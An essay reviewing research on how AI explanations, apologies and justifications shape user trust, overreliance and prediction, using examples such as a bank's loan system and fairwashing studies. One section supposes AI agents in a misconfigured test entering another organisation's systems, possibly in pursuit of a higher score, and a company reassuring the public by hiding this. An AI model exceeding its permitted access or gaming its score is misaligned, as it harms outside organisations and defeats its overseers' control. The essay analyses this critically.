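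In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) describe three functions of an apology: comforting the person who was harmed, showing that the offender accepts the rules, and giving information. They illustrate its parts with Taylor, a café server who spills coffee on a customer's book. Taylor feels awful, admits to having been looking at a phone, promises to keep the phone away and offers to replace the book. The regret may comfort the customer but doesn't help predict the next spill. The detail about the phone does, because the customer can now be wary whenever Taylor is looking at one. The promise should also change what the customer expects, but only if Taylor keeps it.

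Harland and colleagues distinguish between two ways an offender can respond. An offender who promises to follow the rules tries to bring behaviour back into line with what people expected, while one who gives information helps people adjust their expectations to the behaviour. If a chatbot is going to repeat a mistake, its users need the information more than the promise.

Ashktorab and colleagues tested which apologies people prefer from chatbots. They showed 162 online participants conversations in which a user called Alice points out a chatbot's mistake. In one, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks if it would have suggested those careers to a boy. In the others, the chatbot cites an article that doesn't exist or gets the time of a reservation wrong. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. A rote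 apology was little more than "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on regret and the harm to Alice, and an explanatory one described how the mistake happened.

Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies, but preferences varied with the mistake and the person. For the career advice, they favoured the empathic apology because it acknowledged how Alice might feel. The explanatory apology told her that the chatbot's assumption matched stereotypes in its training data. If true, this would have given her reason to expect stereotyped advice on other subjects too. Participants did not clearly prefer any apology for the invented article, although they considered that mistake serious.

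Participants' preferences don't show that explanatory apologies help users anticipate errors, because participants did not have to predict what the chatbot would do next. Every apology came with the same successful correction, and every conversation ended with Alice satisfied. In the career example, a designer who followed these preferences would have given Alice sympathy instead of a warning.

### The case for justification

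Even if a justification could not help the applicant predict anything, the bank would still owe her one, partly because giving it shows respect. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that employees value credible explanations partly for this reason, and also for what they reveal about how and why managers reach decisions. Binns and colleagues note that people can accept a decision as just even when it went against them, so an honest justification may also help someone come to terms with a refusal.

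She also needs reasons if she wants to contest the decision. The clerk's rule lets her check whether the bank added up her debt payments correctly, but to argue that the rule itself is wrong, she has to know why the bank thinks it is right. Once the manager has said that the rule is meant to protect people who are already stretched, she can reply that the loan would have replaced a more expensive one and lowered her repayments. An excuse about a credit agency would give her no argument to answer. Binns and colleagues make a similar point about accountability when they say that we can at least demand that human decision-makers give their reasons, however biased or mistaken they may be.

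A justification also commits the bank to a standard. If the bank says it refuses overstretched borrowers for their own good, then lends to someone with the same income and heavier debts, the refused applicant can accuse it of inconsistency. To avoid this, the bank has to make later decisions match its stated reason, which gives the reason some predictive value it did not have at first.

Organisations may not volunteer justifications when people most need them. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which business students imagined having to lay people off. Those who imagined that their own mismanagement was the cause said they would spend less time explaining the layoffs to their staff. Pharmacists deciding whether to fill a possibly erroneous prescription gave clients fewer explanations the more they felt the decision threatened their legitimacy. This is an argument for requiring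 organisations to give reasons, as some laws on credit and automated decisions already do.

However, a convincing justification can hurt the person who accepts it. Job applicants who got adequate explanations for their rejection sometimes lost confidence in their abilities, presumably because they could not blame an unfair procedure. Laid-off workers who had been in a programme encouraging open communication with management thought the process was fairer but also blamed themselves more, although few blamed themselves much. When the explanation is true, honesty may justify this harm. But if the bank's system refused the applicant because it had mixed up her file with a stranger's, the manager's speech about responsible lending could leave her ashamed of finances that were sound.

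### "We set up the test wrongly"

AI developers can face the same choice between an excuse and an explanation that helps people predict an AI's behaviour. Suppose a company is testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, and the agents enter another organisation's systems. The company could say that it misconfigured the test, which let the agents reach systems that should have been off limits, or it could describe what the agents were trying to achieve.

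The first account is a kind of excuse, even though the company admits a mistake. Bobocel and Zdaniuk cite the psychologist Schlenker's view that an effective excuse can concede some fault if it blames something minor, such as forgetfulness, instead of incompetence. A reader who is told "we misconfigured the test" can predict that agents may get out again if someone leaves another test open, but not whether the agents would try to get past a barrier that was set up properly.

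An account of the agents' aims could help readers predict whether they would enter outside systems again. If they did so in search of anything that would raise their score, readers should expect them to try again whenever something useful lies outside the test. Closing the gap they used might stop them from succeeding, but not from trying. This account makes the agents sound worse, so a company that wanted to reassure the public would have a reason to leave it out. It may also be wrong, particularly if it relies on the agents' own written reasoning, which can omit what influenced them.

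The company could check this by repeating the test with the correct settings and recording how often the agents try to leave. If they keep trying, the misconfiguration explains only how they got out, but if they never try, it may be most of what outsiders need to know.

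## When do reassuring explanations make users complacent?

An explanation of why a tool makes mistakes can give users a reason to keep trusting it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which university students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students initially believed the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even if it was reliable. Students who knew why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, including when this was unwarranted.

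The explanation helps if the aid is reliable, because the students stop rejecting good advice over a few visible mistakes, but if the aid is unreliable, the explanation only excuses its errors. Students who learn that the aid sometimes mistakes a bush for a man can understand why it fails, but they can catch the next error only if they can tell from a slide whether the aid is likely to have made that mistake. Similarly, a loan officer who hears that the bank's system "can struggle with complicated finances" may be glad that someone knows about the problem. But unlike an officer who knows to check self-employed applicants, she still has to guess which files the system is likely to get wrong.

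*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people rely on machines, has terms for this difference. Trust is well *calibrated* if it matches what the machine can do. It has high *specificity* if it attaches to particular functions of the machine instead of the whole. A general account of why an aid makes mistakes raises trust in the whole aid, so it improves calibration only for people who trusted the aid too little. People need specificity to know which slides to check.

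Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. People may trust a machine and still not use it, for example because they are short of time. Users can also rely on a machine too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

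Explanations of single decisions can also make users complacent. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations that make users defer to a system more often can improve their decisions without making them any better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the system about 100 files, and the system is right about 70 of them. Without explanations, she defers half the time, so she accepts 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. With explanations, she defers 60 per cent of the time and accepts 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Since she can only approve or refuse each file, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong answer, and her total of correct decisions rises from 50 to 54 even though she accepts three more of the system's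 mistakes. If the system had been right about only 30 of the files, the same increase in deference would have lowered her total from 50 to 46.

Most experiments report accuracy, and on average explanations improve it very little. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between set answers, and expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals' scores vary.

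| Comparison | Participants | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | About 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, using an AI that explains its answers would raise accuracy by about 5 points compared with working alone. Most of that gain would come from the AI's answers, and less than 1 point would come from the explanations.

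Even the small figure may be too high. Studies with a high risk of bias, for example because they excluded participants after assigning them to groups, found a difference of 0.28, compared with 0.05 in studies with a low risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall difference fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The difference did not vary significantly with the kind of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have to change to get a different answer.

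Haag left out experiments in which people predicted the AI's output, so his figures cover only decisions. They also don't measure overreliance. An average close to zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that they accepted more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones in roughly equal numbers.

### Taking an explanation as a sign of competence

People may accept wrong advice partly because they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. As with the library copier, even an explanation with little content may have this effect. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on claims such as "a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it". Some participants read an explanation of the verdict, others read an explanation of what made the AI more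 or less certain, and a third group read an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. The third group still rated the text 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.12 for explanations of the verdict and 4.98 for explanations of certainty, and said they had used it in about a third of their decisions.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out that language models' citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing can all suggest expertise, and that the models' invented facts read as fluently as real ones. Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

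*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examined which features of an explanation persuade people and which indicate that the answer is right. In trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The researchers tested how well each of 57 explanation features, on its own, predicted whether the agent was right and whether the team chose its answer.

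The best predictors of a correct answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76 per cent accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72 per cent), both as rated by another language model. The teams' choices depended more on surface features of the text, such as quotations (70 per cent) and overlap in wording (63 per cent). The only feature among the six best predictors of both correct answers and the teams' choices was whether the explanation tied its answer to specific evidence, such as a clue in the question.

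These are correlations, so they do not prove that adding quotation marks would have persuaded a team. For example, an agent might quote more when a question is easy. But if players do respond to quotations, an agent that quotes the question and then draws the wrong conclusion could easily mislead them.

### The cost of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with a task against those of accepting the AI's answer. In their experiments, people worked through mazes with help from a simulated AI, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check.

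A simple version of this reasoning shows why an explanation can either encourage checking or discourage it. If checking always catches a mistake, it is worth the effort when

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong refusal costs the bank £200, and the loan officer thinks that 5 per cent of refusals are wrong. Checking a refusal saves the bank £10 on average. If a check takes £15 worth of her time, she will reasonably skip it. An explanation that points to the exact line in the file might bring the cost of checking down to £2, so she should check. But if the explanation also sounds so sensible that she thinks only 0.5 per cent of refusals are wrong, she will expect a check to save just £1 and skip it. If the true rate is still 5 per cent, she has become complacent.

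Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people verify the AI's answer. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see if it crosses a wall. A list of the facts that counted most towards a refusal usually doesn't, because a wrong refusal can come with a list that looks just as reasonable.

A question from the trivia tournament shows how an explanation in words can work like the line through the maze. Teams had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87 per cent confidence. A player who remembers that boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9 can do the sum and see that the more confident agent is wrong. The team had first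 answered nitrogen and kept that answer.

Easy checks don't help people who see no reason to make them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. Lawyers routinely look up cases, and citations exist to make that easy. The citations probably made the brief look more trustworthy, although they were the easiest part to prove false.

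### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment shows how people behave when evidence is easy to reach. Each participant saw eight claims, each with the AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents on which the verdict was based. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

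| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of certainty | Verdict only repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |

People who got a real explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, but they did not use wrong verdicts significantly more often, even though the AI was wrong half the time. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, and the researchers had edited them for consistency, so relying on them may have been a reasonable substitute for reading everything rather than complacency. Some participants said an explanation had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. An explanation that misrepresented the documents might have done more harm. The experiment could also have missed a modest increase in the use of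 wrong verdicts.

The group that read the most evidence still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, so making people look at evidence does not guarantee that they will catch mistakes. Participants did not know where the documents came from, and some judged them by whether they contained statistics.

Convenience probably encouraged people to check. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model's answers came with links to outside sources, and people clicked on at least one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. In the fact-checking experiment the documents opened on the same page, and 64 per cent of participants opened both for every claim. People who trusted the AI more, and so may have most needed to check, tended to use the evidence less and the explanations more, although both correlations were small (−.29 and .26).

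### Attention on the wrong fact

Explanations can also cause mistakes by drawing people's attention to one fact at the expense of others. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, found this in a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there judged how likely each newly registered unemployed person was to be out of work for a year or more. A program gave a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which the counsellor could keep or change. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six facts that had mattered most to the rating, according to SHAP, a feature attribution method. At three others, 77 counsellors saw only the score and the rating. The researchers later compared the counsellors' final judgements with what happened to each person.

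The program tended to associate a college degree with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, whereas counsellors tended to lower the risk rating of people who had one. Wan and colleagues worked this out from the decisions of counsellors who saw no explanations.

Wan and colleagues then looked at 5,728 cases that the program had rated high-risk. Counsellors who saw explanations were less accurate than those who did not, by about 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six facts and by about 14 points when it was. The researchers suggest that seeing a degree listed as a risk made counsellors focus on their disagreement with the program and neglect other facts about the person.

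Most of the extra harm came from cases where counsellors overrode the program, so overreliance was not the main cause. But counsellors who kept the high rating showed a sign of false reassurance. When the explanation listed college education, they were about 0.17 points more confident in their judgement on a five-point scale, but no more accurate. Counsellors who overrode the rating became less confident.

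The experiment is valuable because the counsellors were making real decisions about real people. But the researchers assigned whole job centres to each group, only three per group, so some of the difference could come from the centres. The service also gave counsellors no feedback on whether their judgements were right, so they had little chance to learn whether their assessment of college education was better than the program's.

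The employment program's explanations were faithful to the extent that SHAP correctly identified what had driven each rating. A counsellor could have used them to predict how the program would rate the next graduate. But to know when the program was wrong, she would also have needed to know why having a degree was associated with long-term unemployment in its data, and whether that reason applied to the person in front of her.

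### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common remedy is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's. This forces them to think about the case, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, cite earlier experiments in which people who did this were less likely to follow wrong advice. But such measures can take more time, and people tend to like them less.

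In the trivia tournament, where teams always answered first, people and AI did better together than either did alone. The teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen agent's 59 per cent, but the final answers were right 82 per cent of the time. Teams whose first answer was right switched to an agent's wrong one in only 1.7 per cent of cases. When an agent's right answer could have helped, teams failed to adopt it in 3.9 per cent of cases.

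Every team answered before seeing the agents' answers, so the tournament cannot show how much answering first contributed. The players were also experts who had chosen their own AI teammates and were competing for prizes. They learned from experience too. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time early on and 75 per cent later.

Agreement misled the teams. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other agent's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10 per cent of the time. People who have already decided may treat an AI's agreement as confirmation and look no further. Ibrahim and colleagues add that language models tend to agree with their users, so their agreement may be very weak evidence that an answer is right.

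Doctors can overrely on an AI even after making their own diagnosis. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose patients from descriptions of their symptoms, see a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence score, and then give a final answer. After each case, the doctors learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers considered only cases where a doctor had at first disagreed with the AI:

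overreliance = wrong AI answers the person switched to / all wrong AI answers in those cases

underreliance = right AI answers the person rejected / all right AI answers in those cases

When their trust was high, doctors switched to 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. (The tournament's 1.7 per cent is not comparable, because it is a share of all the times a team started out right, including those when the agents were right too.)

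### Giving reasons against the AI's answer

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct for this by varying the explanation with the user's trust in the AI. When trust was above 8, the AI gave a *counter-explanation*, with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For example, it might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention another illness that could cause the same symptoms. When trust was below 5, the AI gave an ordinary explanation supporting its answer. The researchers tested this approach on doctors and on laypeople answering school science questions.

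When users' trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20 per cent. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13 to 31 per cent. Using both in the same session gave the best overall results.

Both supporting explanations and counter-explanations helped less when people saw them all the time. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate than no explanations. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones, and when the AI's confidence scores were too high, people who trusted it did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. The researchers suspect that people stop reading explanations closely when they see them constantly. Most systems provide supporting explanations by default, and in these experiments those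 were most useful to people who trusted the AI too little.

Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. On the science questions, making people who trusted the AI wait ten seconds before giving their final answer also reduced their mistakes about when to follow it. People with low trust instead saw the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's answer, though the AI did no extra thinking in that time. This did not help them. A pause apparently helped only when people had something to think about.

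These experiments were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople for each version, though Srinivasan and Thomason report similar results with a real language model. The remedy also requires people to rate their trust in the AI after every decision. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not reliably tell when it was high or low. A loan officer might tolerate an occasional ten-second pause, but she would soon tire of rating her trust after every file.

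### Explaining why the AI's answer is better than the user's

People who ask "why this?" often mean "why this and not what I expected?". A *contrastive explanation* answers that question by comparing the AI's choice with an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people learn. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters with different goals and abilities. For instance, running might suit a character who wanted to lose weight better than pilates would.

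Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 more, then another five alone. In most cases, a simulated AI that was right 71 per cent of the time helped with the middle 14. One group got ordinary explanations of the AI's choice of exercise. Another got explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one laypeople would probably have made, which the researchers predicted from other people's answers. A third group chose an exercise first, then got explanations that compared the AI's choice with their own.

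| | Right answers in the final tasks, without AI | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Comparison with the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |

The final scores are adjusted for how well people did in the first five tasks. People learned significantly more from explanations that anticipated their likely choice than from ordinary ones, but these explanations did not reduce overreliance. On tasks where the AI was wrong, people who had its help were right 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people working alone.

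The design of the experiment partly accounts for this. The AI's wrong suggestions were the mistakes laypeople were most likely to make, so some people who matched the AI would have chosen the same exercise without it. When the AI was wrong, the explanation also compared its choice with an even worse one. A reader could agree with that comparison and never consider the right exercise. Similarly, a bank's system could explain why refusing an applicant is better than lending her the full amount, when the best decision would be to lend her half.

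The result for people who chose first is more surprising, because deciding first had reduced overreliance in earlier research. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation of why the AI's choice is better than the person's own may be especially persuasive and so cancel out the benefit of deciding first. People who chose first also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw the predicted comparison straight away.

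Feeling good about the AI did not mean people used it well. People who felt more connected to it, on a measure that included trust, were more accurate overall but also followed its wrong advice more often (r = .22). Those who enjoyed the task more also relied slightly more on wrong advice. Among people who had help from the AI, how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

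Contrastive explanations may still protect people in the long run, because someone who knows more about exercise can more easily notice a bad recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning only at the end of a single session, so the learning may not have lasted. They recommend using these explanations when the AI is confident in its decision. That would avoid many comparisons between two bad options, provided the AI is not also confident when it is wrong.

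## Must a designer choose between prediction and justification?

Suppose the bank's loan officer sees one sentence of explanation beside each of the system's decisions. The bank could use it to warn her that the system often misreads the income of self-employed applicants, or to assure her that the system checks everyone's finances against responsible lending standards. Both sentences may be true. The warning would help her predict the system's mistakes, while the reassurance would help her accept a decision and defend it to a customer.

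The designer faces a trade-off only if the facts that most improve the officer's forecasts differ from those that best defend the decision, and there is too little space, or too little of her attention, for both. The choice may also be biased, because whoever writes the explanation may profit when users accept the system's answers without question.

### A worked example

Suppose salaried applicants make up four fifths of the files, and the system is right about 80 per cent of them. The rest are self-employed, and the system is right about only 55 per cent of those. Working alone, the officer would be right about 70 per cent of both groups. If the warning leads her to follow the system on salaried applicants and judge self-employed ones herself, then

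accuracy with the warning = 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 78 per cent

If the reassurance leads her to accept every decision, then

accuracy with the reassurance = 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 75 per cent

Over 1,000 files, the bank makes 30 more mistakes with the reassurance than with the warning, all of them about self-employed applicants.

The bank could still easily choose the reassurance. Officers who accept everything do better than the 70 per cent they would manage alone, so the reassurance would look like a success in a trial that compared it only with having no AI. Or the bank might ask its officers to rate both sentences out of 5, and the reassurance might get 4.2 and the warning 3.6. This preference would be understandable, since the warning gives officers 200 extra files to judge in every 1,000. They also seldom learn of their mistakes, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant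 would have repaid, so the 30 extra mistakes would hardly affect the ratings. Simulation experiments have also found that such ratings are a poor guide to usefulness.

The warning gives better results only because the officer judges self-employed applicants more accurately than the system does. If an update raised the system's accuracy on them from 55 to 75 per cent, accepting all its recommendations would give an overall accuracy of 79 per cent, while an officer who still followed the old warning would remain at 78.

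A warning can also do harm if she applies it to the wrong files, as people apparently did with some of the descriptions in Stringham and colleagues' experiment. Let d be the share of self-employed files that she judges herself, and f the share of salaried files that she judges herself because the warning has made her suspicious. Judging a self-employed file herself raises the chance of a right decision by 15 percentage points, and judging a salaried one lowers it by 10, so

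accuracy with the warning = 0.75 + (0.2 × 0.15)d − (0.8 × 0.10)f = 0.75 + 0.03d − 0.08f

If she judges every self-employed applicant herself, the warning is worth having as long as she takes over less than 37.5 per cent of the salaried files. If she takes over only half of the self-employed files, that limit falls to about 19 per cent. A vague warning that made her distrust every decision would bring her back to 70 per cent, which is worse than her result with the reassurance.

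### Selling an item or helping people judge it

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films, books and products, face a similar choice. Nunes and Jannach (2020) point out in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* that explanations can help users make better decisions or persuade them to make one particular choice. Researchers in this field call the first ability *effectiveness* and the second *persuasiveness*.

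Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list effectiveness and persuasiveness among seven possible aims of an explanation. The others are transparency, trust, satisfaction, faster decisions and letting users tell the system it is wrong. They note that the aims can support or undermine each other. For example, an effective explanation may increase trust, but a persuasive one may lead to worse decisions. An explanation also can't mention every feature of an item, because phone screens are small and long lists take time to read.

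They measured effectiveness with a method Bilgic and Mooney used in 2005. A person rates an item after reading the explanation, tries the item, and rates it again. The explanation is most effective when the two ratings match. If someone gives a book 6 out of 7 after reading the explanation and 3 after reading the book, the explanation has promoted the book without helping her judge it. Effectiveness in this sense differs slightly from predictive value, since a viewer who learns that a comedy is funny can guess whether she will enjoy it without knowing how the system picks films. But in both cases, an explanation can win acceptance without improving a person's predictions.

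Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments. In one, people rated cameras after reading three facts about each. Some saw the type, brand and price, while others saw the three features, such as zoom, that they had said mattered most to them. Everyone then read Amazon reviews, as a substitute for trying the camera, and rated it again. The film experiments were similar, except that in the last one people watched short films instead of reading reviews.

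| Experiment | Change in item rating, standard explanation | Change in item rating, personalised | Rating of standard explanation | Rating of personalised explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, reviews (first) | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, reviews (second) | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras, reviews | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

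Ratings are on seven-point scales, and a smaller change in rating means a more effective explanation. In the first three experiments, people rated personalised explanations higher but judged the items less accurately with them. Both differences were statistically significant for cameras, but the difference in how much people liked the explanations was not significant in the second film experiment. Personalised explanations also made people readier to judge. People said they couldn't form an opinion of a camera 1.6 per cent of the time with the personalised explanation, compared with 16.7 per cent with the standard one.

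One reason may be that the facts people ask for are not always informative. Film-goers chose the actors more often than any other feature, but an actor who was good in one film may be bad in the next. Tintarev and Masthoff cite earlier research in which mentioning a favourite actor was strongly persuasive.

The pattern did not hold when people watched the films. In that experiment, the personalised explanations often named people that participants had never heard of, including the voices behind cartoon characters, and were no more popular than the standard ones. The most effective explanation only stated whether the film was in a list of the top 50 short films, and it was also the least popular. But people often couldn't form an opinion from it, or gave a rating in the middle of the scale. A middling first rating can never be very far from the second, so the result may overstate how effective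 that explanation was.

People can also be harder to persuade than designers expect. Bilgic and Mooney found that a bar chart biased towards good ratings tended to make people overestimate an item. Tintarev and Masthoff expected bar charts of camera reviews to have the same effect, but they didn't. Some participants distrusted charts with no bad reviews, and one wrote that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good".

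In a more recent experiment, people preferred explanations that left out drawbacks. Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025), in *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, showed 129 people film recommendations with explanations that gave either three attractions, or two attractions and a mild drawback, such as graphic violence in *Inglourious Basterds*. On a five-point scale, explanations with only attractions scored higher for satisfaction (3.38 against 3.02) and trust (3.31 against 2.99). They also scored higher for giving enough information to assess the film (3.44 against 3.18), although they mentioned nothing a viewer might dislike.

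Participants rated only the style and clarity of the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen worse films. The drawback also always came last, which some participants said left a bad impression. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that people may want more balanced explanations when more is at stake, and cite research in which people responded well to hotel explanations that included drawbacks.

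### Which explanations of a car's behaviour people prefer

People also prefer some kinds of explanation to others when a system acts by itself. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people watch animations of a car in traffic and explain its actions in several ways. Another 382 people rated three of these:

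- Teleological explanations give the car's purpose.
- Mechanistic explanations give the things that influenced it.
- Counterfactual explanations describe how a change in the scene would have changed its actions.

Across all 14 scenes, people rated teleological and mechanistic explanations slightly but significantly higher than counterfactual ones. In one scene, the car turned right and stopped at a crossing. A teleological explanation that it was obeying the law and keeping pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while a counterfactual explanation that it could have sped up at once if there had been no pedestrians scored 4.33. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, the better people thought it was, and the more they felt it let them judge when to trust the car.

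The explanation about safety is close to a justification, because it names values that the action served. The counterfactual one is a direct prediction of what the car would do at an empty crossing. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that counterfactual explanations make people better at predicting simple systems, such as a program that judges whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. People in that earlier research also liked counterfactual explanations best, so people don't always prefer the explanations that help them least.

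Participants in the driving experiment did not have to predict anything, and knowing the car's purpose can sometimes help more with prediction than a counterfactual does. A passenger who knows where the car is going can expect it to take another route if the road is closed, but the counterfactual about pedestrians doesn't help with that. The prediction is only reliable if the car actually has that purpose. The people who wrote the explanations were interpreting an animation, so a high rating shows only that their account was plausible.

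### Respectable explanations of unfair systems

A designer can also make an unfair system look justified by describing it with a rule it doesn't use. Suppose the bank's system refuses everyone from a new housing estate. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 live there, and 96 of them have been at their address for less than two years. Only 14 of the other 900 have moved that recently, and the system approves all 14. The bank announces that the system refuses people who have lived at their address for less than two years.

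This rule is false, but it gives the wrong answer for only 18 applicants: the four long-standing residents of the estate and the 14 recent movers from elsewhere. Its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it matches the system's decision, is 98.2 per cent. The rule also sounds reasonable, since a settled address might suggest a reliable borrower. But a woman from the estate who waits two years and reapplies will be refused again.

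The explanation in this example both predicts and justifies the system's decisions, but it is unfaithful. It would get an excellent score on a forward simulation test that used ordinary files. A counterfactual simulation test that changed only how long each applicant had lived at their address would show that it is unfaithful, because the system's decisions would stay the same.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead people about whether a system deserves their trust. This can happen when permitted facts carry the same information as forbidden ones, as length of residence nearly does for the estate.

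They then built such an explanation in four steps:

1. They constructed a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender to classify defendants as risky or not.
2. They divided the facts about defendants into those that users would want an explanation to include, those they would object to, and those they would not mind either way.
3. They had a program search for simple rules that closely matched the classifier's outputs, left out every objectionable fact, and used as many of the desirable ones as possible.
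4. They showed people with expertise in law and criminal justice either the real rules or the substitute, and asked whether they trusted the classifier.

The substitute mentioned facts such as previous time in jail and left out race and gender. Experts who saw it were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw the real rules. If that figure is a ratio of proportions, at most about one in ten of the experts who saw the real rules trusted the classifier.

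In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) automated a similar deception. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects certain ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, generates many lists of if-then rules and looks for ones that closely match an unfair model but score better on a chosen measure of fairness. On models trained with real-world data, it found closely matching lists that were considerably less unfair than the models themselves. It can produce such explanations for a whole model or a single decision.

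Both groups set out to mislead, so their results show that such explanations are possible, but not how common they are. A designer who doesn't mean to mislead could also produce one. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that several explanations of the same system can have high fidelity and still look quite different. If a bank tests ten explanations and publishes the one its customers find most reasonable, it may choose the rule about length of residence without anyone planning to hide the estate.

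### Who gains from reassurance

Companies that provide recommender systems have a reason to prefer persuasion. In *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers and identified whom each aim of explanation serves. Effectiveness serves users, persuasiveness serves providers such as online sellers, and transparency serves the people who design the models. An explanation meant to increase purchases may have to stress whatever sells, even if this isn't what led to the recommendation. Chen and colleagues advise designers to decide beforehand which aims matter most and how much of the others they are willing to sacrifice.

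Honest explanations can also be profitable. Chen and colleagues point out that explanations that serve users well may bring them back and increase sales. In the worked example, the bank bears some of the cost of the 30 extra mistakes, through bad loans and lost customers. A company that sold the system to the bank might bear none of it and might also want its contract renewed, so the bank has good reason not to leave the explanations entirely to the seller.

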